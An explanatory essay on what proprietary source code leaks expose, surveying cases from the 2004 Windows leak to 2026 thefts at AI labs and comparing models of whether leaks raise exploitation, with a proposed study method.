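# What happened after proprietary source code leaked, and what it suggests about exposing an AI lab's security design

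## What a source code leak exposes

Source code is the text developers write to create a program, including the names they choose for its parts and the comments they leave for one another. Companies that sell proprietary software usually keep this text private and give customers a binary, the machine-readable form that a processor runs. A source code leak happens when the text reaches outsiders against the owner's wishes, whether through a break-in, a disgruntled employee or a publishing mistake. Parts of Microsoft's Windows source code leaked in 2004 and again in 2020. In May 2026 alone, internal code leaked from GitHub (the code-hosting company), OpenAI and the French AI developer Mistral.

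Many owners rely partly on the secrecy of their code for security, and a leak gives outsiders a chance to see how much protection that secrecy provided. This matters to AI labs too, because they keep the design of their own defences confidential. Judging what a leak exposed requires knowing how much an outsider could already work out from the binary.

### From source code to binary and back

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions in stages, and *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) explains that each stage loses information. The first stage discards the comments. Later ones turn named data structures into positions in memory, and loops and conditions into jumps from one instruction to another. To make the program run faster, compilers also copy short functions into the places that call them, unroll loops and delete code that can never run. Many vendors then "strip"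 the binary by deleting its table of function names and locations, which saves space and makes analysis harder.

Take a short function in the C language, invented here for illustration, that decides whether a user may try another password:

```c
/* Block after five failures.
   TODO: count per network address as well */
bool login_allowed(const struct account *acct)
{
    return acct->failed_logins < MAX_FAILED_LOGINS;
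}
```

After compiling and stripping, a decompiler (a tool that turns a binary back into something resembling source code) would produce roughly this:

```c
bool FUN_00101a40(long param_1)
{
    return *(int *)(param_1 + 0x18) < 5;
}
```

The compiled program keeps the rule, including the number five, but not any explanation of its purpose. An analyst sees five compared with the value 24 bytes into some block of memory, and has to study the rest of the program to learn that the comparison concerns logins. The comment in which the developer admitted that the check has a gap is also gone.

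*Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function from an open-source project that was compiled and then decompiled. The function's single line of logic became a longer block with a branch in it, and the decompiler got several variable types wrong. The paper distinguishes an "algorithmic channel" in source code, which the processor needs, from a "natural language channel", which only people need. Compilation preserves the algorithmic channel but destroys most of the natural language channel.

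Reverse engineering means working out how a program works from its binary or its behaviour. It recovers a version of the program, but rarely the original. Lacomis and colleagues show two differently written loops that compile to identical instructions, so no tool could determine from those instructions which loop the developer wrote. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 405 studies in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, also describe a decompiler as rebuilding what it can from the information that remains.

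Machine learning has narrowed the gap by guessing names and structure. Lacomis and colleagues' system predicted the developers' exact variable names up to 74.3% of the time. *SK2Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to recover a program's structure and a second to propose names. About 70% of the recovered programs ran correctly on one standard set of test problems and about 60% on another. Both sets consist of small, self-contained exercises that are far simpler than an operating system.

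A readable guess can also be wrong. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested such methods on 45,000 samples and found that stripping mostly hurt readability, while aggressive optimisation lowered performance more generally. They warn that a language model may return clean code that behaves slightly differently from the binary. That difference can mislead someone looking for a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids), because the flaw may depend on small details of behaviour.

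A decompiler cannot recover material that was never in the binary, such as the tests, the build files that specify how to assemble the program, and the record of who changed what and why. Outsiders start with even less when the program is a hosted service, because it runs on the owner's servers and customers see only its behaviour. A leak of a website's code therefore reveals more new information than a leak of the code for a program that customers already have on their disks.

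Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code falls between the two. Its client runs on customers' machines, but in March 2026 a map file, which links shipped code to the original source code, exposed about 513,000 readable lines. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes the exposed code as the client-side framework. The file did not contain the model.

### What else sits in a repository

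Developers keep source code in a repository, which stores a program's files and their change history. Most of its contents are usually program logic. The French security firm CrowdSec (2026) reported that its own leak included the code of its web console, some cloud routines, connectors and automations. Knowing how such parts work is design knowledge, which is different from the other things thieves find in the same files.

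Embedded secrets are the part of leaked code that an intruder can use most immediately. These are passwords, access tokens and private keys that someone left in the code, and they remain in its history even after being deleted from the current version. In November 2023 intruders, probably working for a state, copied 76 of the 11,904 repositories of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the company then searched the copied code for embedded secrets and changed them. The copied repositories also covered Cloudflare's backup processes and the configuration of its global network. Such information doesn't give an intruder access by itself, but it reveals internal addresses and systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) lists internal configuration data alongside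 source code in the theft from GitHub.

A publisher signs its releases with a private signing key, and customers' machines check the signature before they install anything. A code-signing certificate ties the key to a named publisher. Anyone who steals the private key can pass off a malicious program as the publisher's own.

Repositories also contain notes about bugs, from "TODO" comments to full reports of unfixed flaws. Attackers who get these notes don't have to find the flaws themselves. F5, a maker of network equipment, disclosed in October 2025 that intruders had taken part of its source code along with information on vulnerabilities it had not yet made public.

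A source code leak can also expose business material. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the thieves' list of archives includes model code, tools for finance, health and law, and projects named after clients, one of them apparently a tender for the drug company Pfizer. File names on a criminal forum are weak evidence of what the files contain, and Mistral maintains that the thieves reached only non-critical repositories. Leaks can also reveal unreleased plans, as in the 2023 theft from the games company Riot, which included experimental game modes. Personal data can leak too. Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta's GitHub* reports that it made up 1% of what thieves took from Meta and affected about 1,500 people.

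### Secrets that change and designs that stay

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on its own secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Another is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. A designer who follows both puts all the necessary secrecy into something small and replaceable. Protection that lasts only while attackers do not know how a system is built is called obscurity.

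GitHub's response in May 2026 shows that some secrets are much harder to replace than others. In *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub says it discovered the compromise on a Monday and replaced its critical secrets that day and into Tuesday, starting with the most dangerous. The signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines, took longer. GitHub announced the precautionary change on 26 May, and every administrator had to install a new public key because servers without it will reject future upgrades. After OpenAI's breach, its Mac users also had to update their applications because the company was replacing the affected certificates, the Russian trade outlet CNews reports in *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).

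An operating system's design can't be replaced in a week. Windows XP had been out of support for six years when its code leaked in 2020. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Source Code Leaked, Posted to 4chan (Update, It Works)* (2020) suggested that the code might hold clues to Windows 10, because Microsoft had developed Windows as one long series of updates. That was speculation at the time, though the two versions do share ancestry. CrowdSec, by contrast, says that most of its leaked code had changed significantly in the four months before it learned of the theft. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a small firm that runs its software on its own servers can rewrite it far faster than a vendor whose product runs on other people's machines.

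### The same software with new readers

A source code leak comes close to a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one condition and so allows a before-and-after comparison. Microsoft learned on 12 February 2004 that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating online. The leak changed only who could read the code, and customers' copies of Windows still had the same flaws. If secrecy had been holding attackers back, attacks should have become easier from about that date.

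But a leak rarely takes code from having no outside readers to being open to everyone. When Windows code leaked, Microsoft (2004) said that customers, partners and governments could already read Windows code lawfully under two of its programmes. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the criminal group TeamPCP offered Mistral's code to a single buyer for about $25,000 and threatened to give it away if none came forward. A sale to one buyer and a free download are very different treatments in an experiment of this kind. The date of exposure can also be unclear. Thieves copied CrowdSec's code in May 2026, and the company found out on 16 September. That same month, Mistral denied a second breach when code resembling the files taken from it in May went on sale, according to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. A stolen password in the same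 files complicates the comparison further, because an attack that uses it shows nothing about the value of hiding the design.

A leak also differs from open-source publication, which gives outside defenders permission to read the code and propose repairs. In 2004 Microsoft declared that posting, downloading or using the leaked Windows code was illegal, wrote to people who had downloaded it, and placed warnings on file-sharing networks. That was Microsoft's reading of copyright and trade secret law, and courts in different countries might rule differently. Still, the legal risk will tend to keep security firms with lawyers away from such code, but it won't deter criminals. It doesn't deter all law-abiding people either. Copies of the Claude Code files drew tens of thousands of stars and forks on GitHub within hours, while security researchers warned that leaked code is not open source and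 advised people to leave it alone. A leak may therefore give attackers the code while keeping out many of the people who would have helped fix it, though how much this favors attackers is disputed.

### Lapsus$

Several of the best-known cases came in one season from Lapsus$, a loose band of extortionists, many of them teenagers, with members in Britain and Brazil. The group broke into large companies, copied data, threatened to publish it, and boasted of its thefts on Telegram. Its methods took little technical skill. Members bought stolen passwords and session tokens, talked help desks into resetting accounts, and hijacked phone numbers to intercept login codes. They also flooded employees with login prompts until someone approved one, and openly offered money to insiders.

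A hacking group's big source code thefts began with the chipmaker Nvidia in late February 2022. Samsung followed in early March, then the online marketplace Mercado Libre, then Microsoft around 20 March and the software contractor Globant at the end of the month. London police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 that March. In August 2023, a London jury found that two teenagers had carried out attacks for the group.

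### The main leaks from 2004 to 2026

The May 2026 thefts relied on developers' own tools. TeamPCP planted malware in TanStack, a popular collection of free software for building web interfaces, and stole credentials from the machines that installed it. Mistral and OpenAI both traced their losses to this campaign. At CrowdSec, the thieves used a token tied to a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026). GitHub's intruder got in through a malicious add-on for a code editor.

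The leak sizes in the table below are a poor guide to importance. Many come from thieves who were trying to sell what they stole, and repository counts depend on how a company divides its code. CrowdSec's count of 300 also includes more than 130 repositories that were already public.

| Date | Owner | How the code got out | Size | Contents | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2004 | Microsoft | Appeared online; Microsoft ruled out a breach of its own network | Not given | Parts of Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 | Microsoft |
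| Jul 2015 | Hacking Team, an Italian spyware vendor | Outside intruder | About 400 GB | Spyware source code, exploits, email | Press reports |
| Aug 2016 to Apr 2017 | US National Security Agency, by most accounts | Published by a group called the Shadow Brokers; route unknown | Not established | Attack tools, largely as working programs | Press reports |
| Apr 2020 | Valve | Reposting of code once shared with partners | Not given | Code for *Counter-Strike* and *Team Fortress 2* | Valve, press reports |
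| Sep 2020 | Microsoft | Posted to the forum 4chan, then shared by torrent | 42.9 GB, older leaks included | Windows XP and Server 2003 | Tom's Hardware |
| Jun 2021 | Electronic Arts | Purchased login cookie, then a deceived help desk | 780 GB claimed | *FIFA 21* and the Frostbite game engine | The thieves |
| Oct 2021 | Twitch | Server configuration error | About 125 GB | Site code, internal tools, payments to streamers | Twitch, press reports |
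| Feb 2022 | Nvidia | Lapsus$ | 1 TB claimed | Graphics software, staff credentials, code-signing certificates | Nvidia, the thieves |
| Mar 2022 | Samsung | Lapsus$ | 190 GB claimed | Code for Galaxy devices | Samsung, the thieves |
| Mar 2022 | Microsoft | Lapsus$, through one account | About 37 GB | Parts of Bing, Bing Maps and Cortana | Microsoft, press reports |
| Dec 2022 | Slack | Stolen employee tokens | Not given | Some private repositories | Communications of the ACM |
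| 2023 | Riot Games | Deceived staff | Not given | Two games and an old anti-cheat system | Communications of the ACM |
| Mar 2023 | Twitter | Posted on GitHub; the company suspected a former employee | Not given | Platform code and internal tools | Communications of the ACM |
| Nov 2023 | Cloudflare | Stolen credentials | 76 repositories | Backup processes, network configuration, encrypted secrets | Communications of the ACM |
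| Disclosed Oct 2025 | F5 | Long-running intrusion by a state-linked group | Not given | Part of the BIG-IP product code, notes on undisclosed flaws | F5 |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Map file published by accident | About 513,000 lines in 1,906 files | Claude Code client | Help Net Security |
| May 2026 | Mistral | TanStack malware | About 450 repositories and 5 GB claimed | Code for training and running models, by the thieves' description | TechRadar |
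| May 2026 | OpenAI | TanStack malware on two employees' machines | A limited set of repositories | Internal code and credentials | CNews |
| May 2026 | GitHub | Poisoned editor add-on on an employee's machine | About 3,800 repositories | Internal code, some excerpts of customer support exchanges | GitHub |
| May 2026 | CrowdSec | Token tied to a former employee's account | About 170 private repositories | Web console, cloud routines, connectors | CrowdSec, The Hacker News |
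| Disclosed Oct 2026 | Meta | Stolen employee credential | Not given | Product code, business data, some personal data | Cybernews |

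## Three views of how much a leak matters

After the Windows leaks of 2004 and 2020, security firms warned that new attacks would follow. When intruders later read Microsoft's code, the company said this added no risk. Others, some of them inside Microsoft, thought the code mattered much less than the keys that might be stored with it.

On the map view, leaked source code shows attackers where the flaws are. On the open-book view, a leak changes little, because attackers could already read the binary and sound security does not rest on secrecy. On the keys view, nearly all the damage comes from passwords and keys left in the code.

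### The map view

On 12 February 2004, the day Microsoft confirmed that parts of Windows were circulating, Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense gave the classic warning that flaws in Windows NT and Windows 2000 "will likely be much easier to discover and exploit". *No Rumor* (Fisher, 2004) also reports his remark that the code was spreading quickly among malicious hackers. Dunham advised organisations to adopt "predictive and rapid response intelligence systems", and iDefense sold roughly that kind of service.

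Unit 42, the research team of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, gave a stronger warning in 2020. It wrote that the Windows XP and Server 2003 code offered attackers "infinite possibilities to discover new vulnerabilities and improve their techniques". Its best argument was that Microsoft no longer supported either system, so a flaw found in the leaked code would probably never be fixed. Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* adds figures from American networks in 2018 and 2019. About 83% of medical imaging devices ran an unsupported operating system, and 11% still ran XP. Among about 100 hospital customers, 12% of the network segments with medical devices contained at least one machine running an outdated version of Windows, from which an intruder could move to neighbouring machines.

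But the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The firm counted 741 publicly known vulnerabilities in XP, 239 of them critical. An attacker targeting a scanner that nobody has updated for years may not need a new vulnerability. The Hacker News argued at the time that the leak hardly made XP machines more of a target, because they probably had plenty of unpatched flaws already. It worried more about flaws that XP might share with Windows 10.

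Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge who did not share the map view's conclusion, describes two ways source code speeds up the search for bugs. Most bugs are in recently added code, and source code makes the new parts easier to identify. It also saves time when a researcher publishes a new type of attack. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), Anderson points out that anyone can browse the source code of the free operating system Linux to see whether such an attack applies, while an attacker targeting Windows first has to construct test cases and write tools.

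Anderson also gives the example of the special processors that banks had used for some 20 years to protect cash machine PINs. Few people outside the payment industry had studied their design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and he judged the technology "largely ineffective". No source code had leaked, but the processors were getting more attention, as also tends to happen after a leak.

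Microsoft argued for the map view in May 2002, when nine US states were asking a federal court to make it share more technical information with competitors. Jim Allchin, a senior executive, testified that this could damage national security. According to eWeek's *Allchin Raises the Bar in Arrogance*, he said that the more virus writers knew about Windows' anti-virus mechanisms, the easier it would be to disable them. The article counters that the Melissa virus had switched off protections in Microsoft Office using only published programming interfaces. It also quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wanted designs published so that they would be discussed "instead of being broken in secret".

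Allchin had an obvious motive, since Microsoft did not want to help its competitors. But his most telling statement did the company no good. Carlson (2002), in *Allchin*, reports that he acknowledged some Microsoft code was too flawed to disclose safely. Secrecy provided some of the protection for code in that condition.

### The open-book view

By the end of 2020 Microsoft was saying the reverse. It had found malicious versions of software from its supplier SolarWinds on its network, and an intruder it believed to be working for a state had used an internal account to read source code. Microsoft (2020) said that its products "do not rely on the secrecy of source code" and that its threat models assume attackers know the code, and concluded that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk". After the Lapsus$ theft in March 2022, Microsoft (2022) repeated the point in nearly the same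 words.

The company's reasoning starts with "inner source", its term for letting its developers read one another's code much as open-source developers do. Secrecy is a poor foundation for security when so many people can read the code. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, engineers assume that attackers have the code and don't rely on any protection that fails once someone reads it. Skilled analysts can also recover information from a binary, so the leak seems to give attackers little that they lacked.

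However, a threat model covers the protections that engineers designed and does not remove their mistakes, which account for most vulnerabilities. A company can truthfully say that nothing in its design depends on secrecy while its code contains many errors that are easier to find with the source code. SC Media raised this objection to Microsoft's statement, noting that source code could in theory let an attacker spot or infer weak points.

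The statement also applies only to companies that work this way. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* quotes an interviewee named Williams, who says that many software vendors, including security vendors, do rely on the secrecy of their code. He dates Microsoft's big push for secure development to Windows Vista, which the company designed on the assumption that the code might become public someday. The two big Windows leaks contained code from NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003, which all came before Vista. Microsoft's assurances, even if they hold for its current products, are little evidence of how secure that older code was.

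The company reversed its position between 2002 and 2020, and each position suited it at the time. In 2002 it was resisting disclosure, and in 2020 and 2022 it was reassuring customers after a break-in. The later statements may still be true, since the engineering may have improved, but they are evidence of the company's policy and don't measure what attackers gained.

### The keys view

Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, took the keys view in the same court case in which Allchin testified. He said in a deposition that only cryptographic keys and their locations needed to be exempt from disclosure to protect Windows. eWeek's *Error in MS Protocol Could Compromise Security* reports that Allchin, his Microsoft colleague, disagreed.

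Later intrusions suggest that thieves often share Needham's priorities. After investigating the SolarWinds intrusion, Microsoft (2021) reported that in nearly all the repositories involved, the intruders had opened only a few files, which they found by searching. Their search terms suggested they were looking for secrets. Microsoft checked current and past versions of the code and said it found no live production credentials. Its 2022 account of Lapsus$ says that once inside a company, the group also searched code repositories, document sites and chat channels for passwords that would give it more access.

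A thief can use a working password without understanding the program it came from. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding passwords and other secrets in code, examined the Microsoft code that Lapsus$ published. Its *Latest from Microsoft Lapsus Breach* reports several hundred apparent secrets and argues that many would have given access to internal systems, but the company did not test whether any of them worked.

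Still, search terms show what intruders hoped to find, which is not necessarily what could hurt the owner most. The SolarWinds intruders also downloaded source code from a small number of repositories, including some of the code for the security and identity components of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They may have wanted more time to search it for passwords, or they may have wanted the design. Even GitGuardian, whose business depends on embedded secrets, calls stolen source code valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

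The keys view and the open-book view fit together well, and Microsoft's statements support both. They differ when a leaked repository is full of live keys, because someone who believes only that designs needn't be secret might badly underestimate how much that leak matters.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Easier bug-finding helps attackers, as the map view assumes, but it also helps defenders. Anderson compared the two effects and argued that, under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He first presented this result in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

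He begins with reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how software improves under testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. After ten minutes they might find a bug that appears every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour, with luck, one that appears every 42 minutes. The remaining bugs appear less and less often, so each further improvement takes longer.

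To make this precise, let bug number *i* cause a failure with probability Eᵢ in any one random test. The probability that it remains undetected after *t* tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). The probability E that the next test fails is the sum, over all the bugs, of the chance that each has survived times the chance that it now shows itself:

```
E = Σ Eᵢ · e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t
```

(The sum in Anderson's main text leaves out the weight Eᵢ, but the integral in his appendix includes it.) K reflects the initial quality of the code and is lower for better code. The approximation on the right depends on how the bugs are distributed across failure rates. Anderson's appendix gives the density of bugs with failure rate ε in a large, well-tested program as about K/ε, which means many rare bugs and few common ones. Multiplying that density by ε and by the survival probability e^(−εt), then integrating over all rates,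 gives K/t, so doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the vendor withholds the source code, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Two things happen:

- Each remaining bug is λ times less likely to show itself in the next test, which divides the failure rate by λ.
- All the earlier testing was λ times less productive as well. It was worth only t/λ tests, so more bugs remain, and this multiplies the failure rate by λ.

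```
E ≈ (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t
```

Closed software has more bugs left in it, but each is λ times harder to find. These effects cancel, so an attacker needs as long to find a bug as in open software. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

Anderson assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that they are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. He uses a rough check to show that real software doesn't behave like this. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, so if users count as testers, it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable, but both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson wants to show which departures from these assumptions matter, and he does not discuss leaks.

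His comparison assumes, without listing it as a condition, that λ changes for both sides at once, and a leak breaks that assumption. When an owner opens its code, attackers and outside testers both work λ times faster. A leak speeds up the attackers but not the owner's engineers, who already had the source code. Outside testers could also gain from a leak, but legal risk keeps many of them away, because a researcher who reports a bug found in stolen code is admitting to having read it.

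In an invented example, K is 1, λ is 5, and outsiders have tested a closed program for 10,000 hours. Their work is equivalent to 2,000 hours of testing with source code. An attacker without the source code should need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw, and one who has it should need about 2,000.

If the owner had published the code, outside testers could use it to restore the old 10,000-hour barrier with 8,000 more hours of work. After a leak, they would need 40,000 hours because they would still be working without the code. The owner could also assign its own staff to do the 8,000 hours of work, which would take four people about a year. On these assumptions, a leak gives attackers an advantage, but a temporary one if the owner pays for the review.

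Even that remedy was missing for Windows XP in 2020, because Microsoft no longer routinely fixed its bugs. Anderson's assumption of immediate repair therefore also failed, and the leak could help attackers indefinitely. This justifies Unit 42's alarm better than the phrase "infinite possibilities" does.

People who hold the map view think λ is large, while those who hold the open-book view think it is close to 1 for anyone who matters. Better decompilers lower λ. The formula doesn't cover the keys view, because a stolen password is not a bug that testing would have found.

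Anderson also gives an example that bears on who gains from a leak. A system has a million bugs, each of which appears once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours, while a defender who tests for a million hours has roughly a one in a thousand chance of having found that bug first. If source code makes the search five times faster, the attacker needs only 200 hours. That could matter a great deal to a lone hacker with a job, but less to a state service, which could have paid for the 1,000 hours anyway.

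### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, came to the same problem through two conflicting slogans. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while the military says "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases.

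| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already find | Open source: outsiders repair what they read |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of hidden defences | Information sharing: a warning that both sides can use |

The open-source case assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of the defences, and spreads good defences to other people. A leak does little to improve or spread defences, because few outsiders will send the owner repairs and nobody can lawfully build on the code. That puts most leaks in the left-hand column. A leak belongs in either the public domain case or the military case depending on how much attackers already knew, which is what the map and open-book views disagree about. Embedded secrets are simpler, because Swire makes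 an exception for private keys, passwords and safe combinations, which owners should never disclose.

In Swire's account, what attackers already know depends on what they can learn from repeated attacks. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), describes a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it, and if somebody posts its location on the internet, everyone will. The owner can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere. With a hidden camera, a trespasser can come and go many times without learning where it is.

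Mass-market software resembles the pit. Someone who owns a copy can easily attack it a thousand times at home and tell others what worked. Secrecy soon stops protecting it, so Swire's model supports the open-book view for a product like Windows. In the model, secrecy matters more where attackers get few attempts or learn little from each one. A hosted service lies somewhere between, because every probe passes through the owner's machines and the owner may notice it.

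The model has no numbers and only ranks its factors as high or low, so *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a favourable review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls it "semi-mathematical". Dave Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, rejected the comparison between physical and computer security outright. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and contrasted this with noticing that someone had stolen your chair. This is a serious objection because Swire expects defenders to learn from repeated attacks, and they can't learn from attacks they never see.

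Swire also warned against taking an owner's reasons at face value. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely separate questions, but Allchin mixed them in his testimony.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* tested one part of the model empirically by comparing attacks on vulnerabilities that became fully public with attacks on those under limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This confirms that information can help attackers. But those attackers learned of flaws that someone had already found, while a reader of leaked source code still has to find them, so the result applies more directly to stolen bug reports than to source code.

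### What each view predicts

The people quoted above gave no dates or rates, so their claims are hard to test as stated. The predictions below instead follow from the mechanism behind each view. For example, finding a flaw in source code and building an exploit (a working method of using the flaw) takes time, while a stolen password works until its owner changes it.

Attacks could rise after a leak under either the map view or the keys view, so a rise alone would not show which is right. The timing and route of the attacks are better evidence. Within days of the 2004 leak, someone published a flaw in how the leaked code handled bitmap images. That is not enough to establish the map view, which also requires that attackers used such flaws against real victims more than they would have without the leak.

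| Question | Map view | Open-book view | Keys view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does exploitation rise? | Yes, through newly found flaws in the leaked product and in products that share its code | No more than for similar products whose code did not leak | Yes, against the owner and anyone who trusts its keys, if the code held live secrets |
| How soon? | Over weeks or months, and for years if nobody fixes the product | No change that follows the date of the leak | Within hours or days, ending once the owner has replaced the secrets |
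| Through which part of the leak? | Program logic, comments and signs of which code is new | No part in particular | Passwords, access tokens and private keys |
| Which attackers gain? | Mainly those who can find flaws in source code but struggle with binaries | Almost none, since capable attackers could already read the binary | Whoever gets the files first, even with little skill |

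## How to tell whether exploitation rose after a leak

A limited search of preprints and the wider web found no published study that measures exploitation before and after a source code leak. Claims about the effect of leaks are based on individual cases, such as the bitmap flaw published within days of the 2004 Windows leak.

To measure the effect, a researcher needs something to count and an estimate of what the count would have been without the leak. The closest existing study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), examines Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It compares those firms with firms that had no access, before and after April 2026. The programme changed how easily one group of people could find flaws in known products from a known date.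 A leak does roughly the same, so much of the method would carry over.

### What to count

CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, are the easiest thing to count. The records are free and give the date, the product and usually the severity. But the number of CVEs depends heavily on how many people are looking and what tools they have. By June 2026 the Glasswing firms were publishing more than four times as many as in an average month of 2025, while Mosk found no detectable change in how many vulnerabilities attackers used. Anyone studying the May 2026 thefts from GitHub or Mistral will have to separate their effect from this surge. CVE counts also omit every flaw that its finder keeps private and many flaws in hosted services.

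A second candidate is the number of public exploits, meaning code anyone can download that shows how to use a flaw. Researchers write much of this code as a demonstration. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers nearly 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of them and evidence of attacks for 3.7%, but only 1.3% had both. Counting public exploits would therefore miss about two thirds of the vulnerabilities known to have been attacked, and about four fifths of those it counted would have no recorded attack.

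Public exploits offer weak evidence about whether readable source code matters. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) compared the ten leading open-source and ten leading closed-source products in the CVE records. On average, demonstration code existed for 19.72% of the open-source products' vulnerabilities and 10.99% of the closed-source products'. But individual products varied so much that the paper reports no significant effect of openness. For example, the figure was 0.50% for the open-source machine-learning library TensorFlow and 19.16% for Apple's closed-source iOS. The products also differ in popularity, age and purpose, so the comparison can't show much about the effect of openness either way.

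Exploitation in the wild, the use of an exploit against real victims, is closer to what people fear after a leak. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists vulnerabilities with known exploitation in its KEV catalog, and the security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger list. Both depend on somebody noticing an attack and reporting it. Mosk found that CISA's catalog included 72% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the Glasswing firms' products, but only 6% of those in Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras. For the Chinese products, the first public evidence of an attack appeared a median of 175 days after the vulnerability became public. If a router maker's code leaked, CISA's catalog might include few of the vulnerabilities used to attack home users, because it focuses on US government networks. CISA started the catalog only in November 2021, so its entry dates can't show when attacks followed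 the Windows leaks of 2004 and 2020.

Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers use before the vendor has a patch. They are the most direct test of the map view, because a thief who finds a new flaw in leaked code has a zero-day. But zero-days are rare, with about four a month across all the Glasswing firms, and the count includes only those that defenders catch.

The Glasswing figures also show why a study should count exploited vulnerabilities rather than measure the share that are exploited. The number of zero-days did not change, but their share of the firms' published flaws fell by 60% to 70%, depending on the comparison group, because the firms published many more flaws that attackers weren't using. If a leak led researchers to report many more flaws, the share could fall in the same way even while attacks increased.

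The last candidate is hits on honeypots, which are decoy machines put online to record attacks. They can catch attacks that no victim reports, but mainly when attackers scan widely. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) examined 473 vulnerabilities from 2019 with evidence of exploitation. For three quarters of them, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected an attempt. If decoys attract attackers about as often as ordinary organisations do, a network of 1,000 decoys would have at most a 9% chance of seeing a given one of those flaws in use. Honeypots also record attempts against software that the target doesn't run, and some of the "attacks" are security tests. An attacker with a valuable zero-day will try hard to avoid them.

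For most leaks, the number of exploited vulnerabilities in the combined catalogs is probably the best of these measures, but it needs a fixed window. Mosk counts exploitation within 30, 60 or 90 days of publication and excludes flaws published too recently to have been observed for the full window. Otherwise, last month's flaws would look safe because attackers had had little time to use them.

### Comparing code inside and outside the leak

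Many leaks contain only part of a product, and this makes a useful comparison possible. Attackers could newly read the components inside the leaked tree (the leaked set of files and folders) but still had only the binary for the rest. A study could proceed like this:

1. Sort the product's components into those inside and those outside the leaked tree, using its file listing.
2. Assign each exploited vulnerability to a component, using the vendor's security notices.
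3. Count the exploited vulnerabilities in each group over equal periods before and after the leak.
4. Divide the growth inside the leak by the growth outside it.

In an invented case, the count inside the leaked tree rises from 4 to 9 and the count outside it from 5 to 6:

```
(9 / 4) / (6 / 5) ≈ 1.9
```

Exploited vulnerabilities grew 1.9 times as much in the leaked components as in the others. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed the whole product equally, such as a jump in its popularity or a general increase in attacks. But the counts are so small that the usual 95% interval around the ratio runs from about 0.35 to 10, so the result is compatible with a large fall, no effect or a tenfold rise.

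The method assumes that exploitation would have changed by the same proportion in both groups if nothing had leaked. The leaked components can be attacked more heavily from the start without biasing the comparison, but a difference in trend would bias it. Mosk checked the equivalent assumption by looking for diverging trends before the programme began and by pretending that it had begun a year earlier, and found no difference with either check. Both checks would also work for a leak, given enough events.

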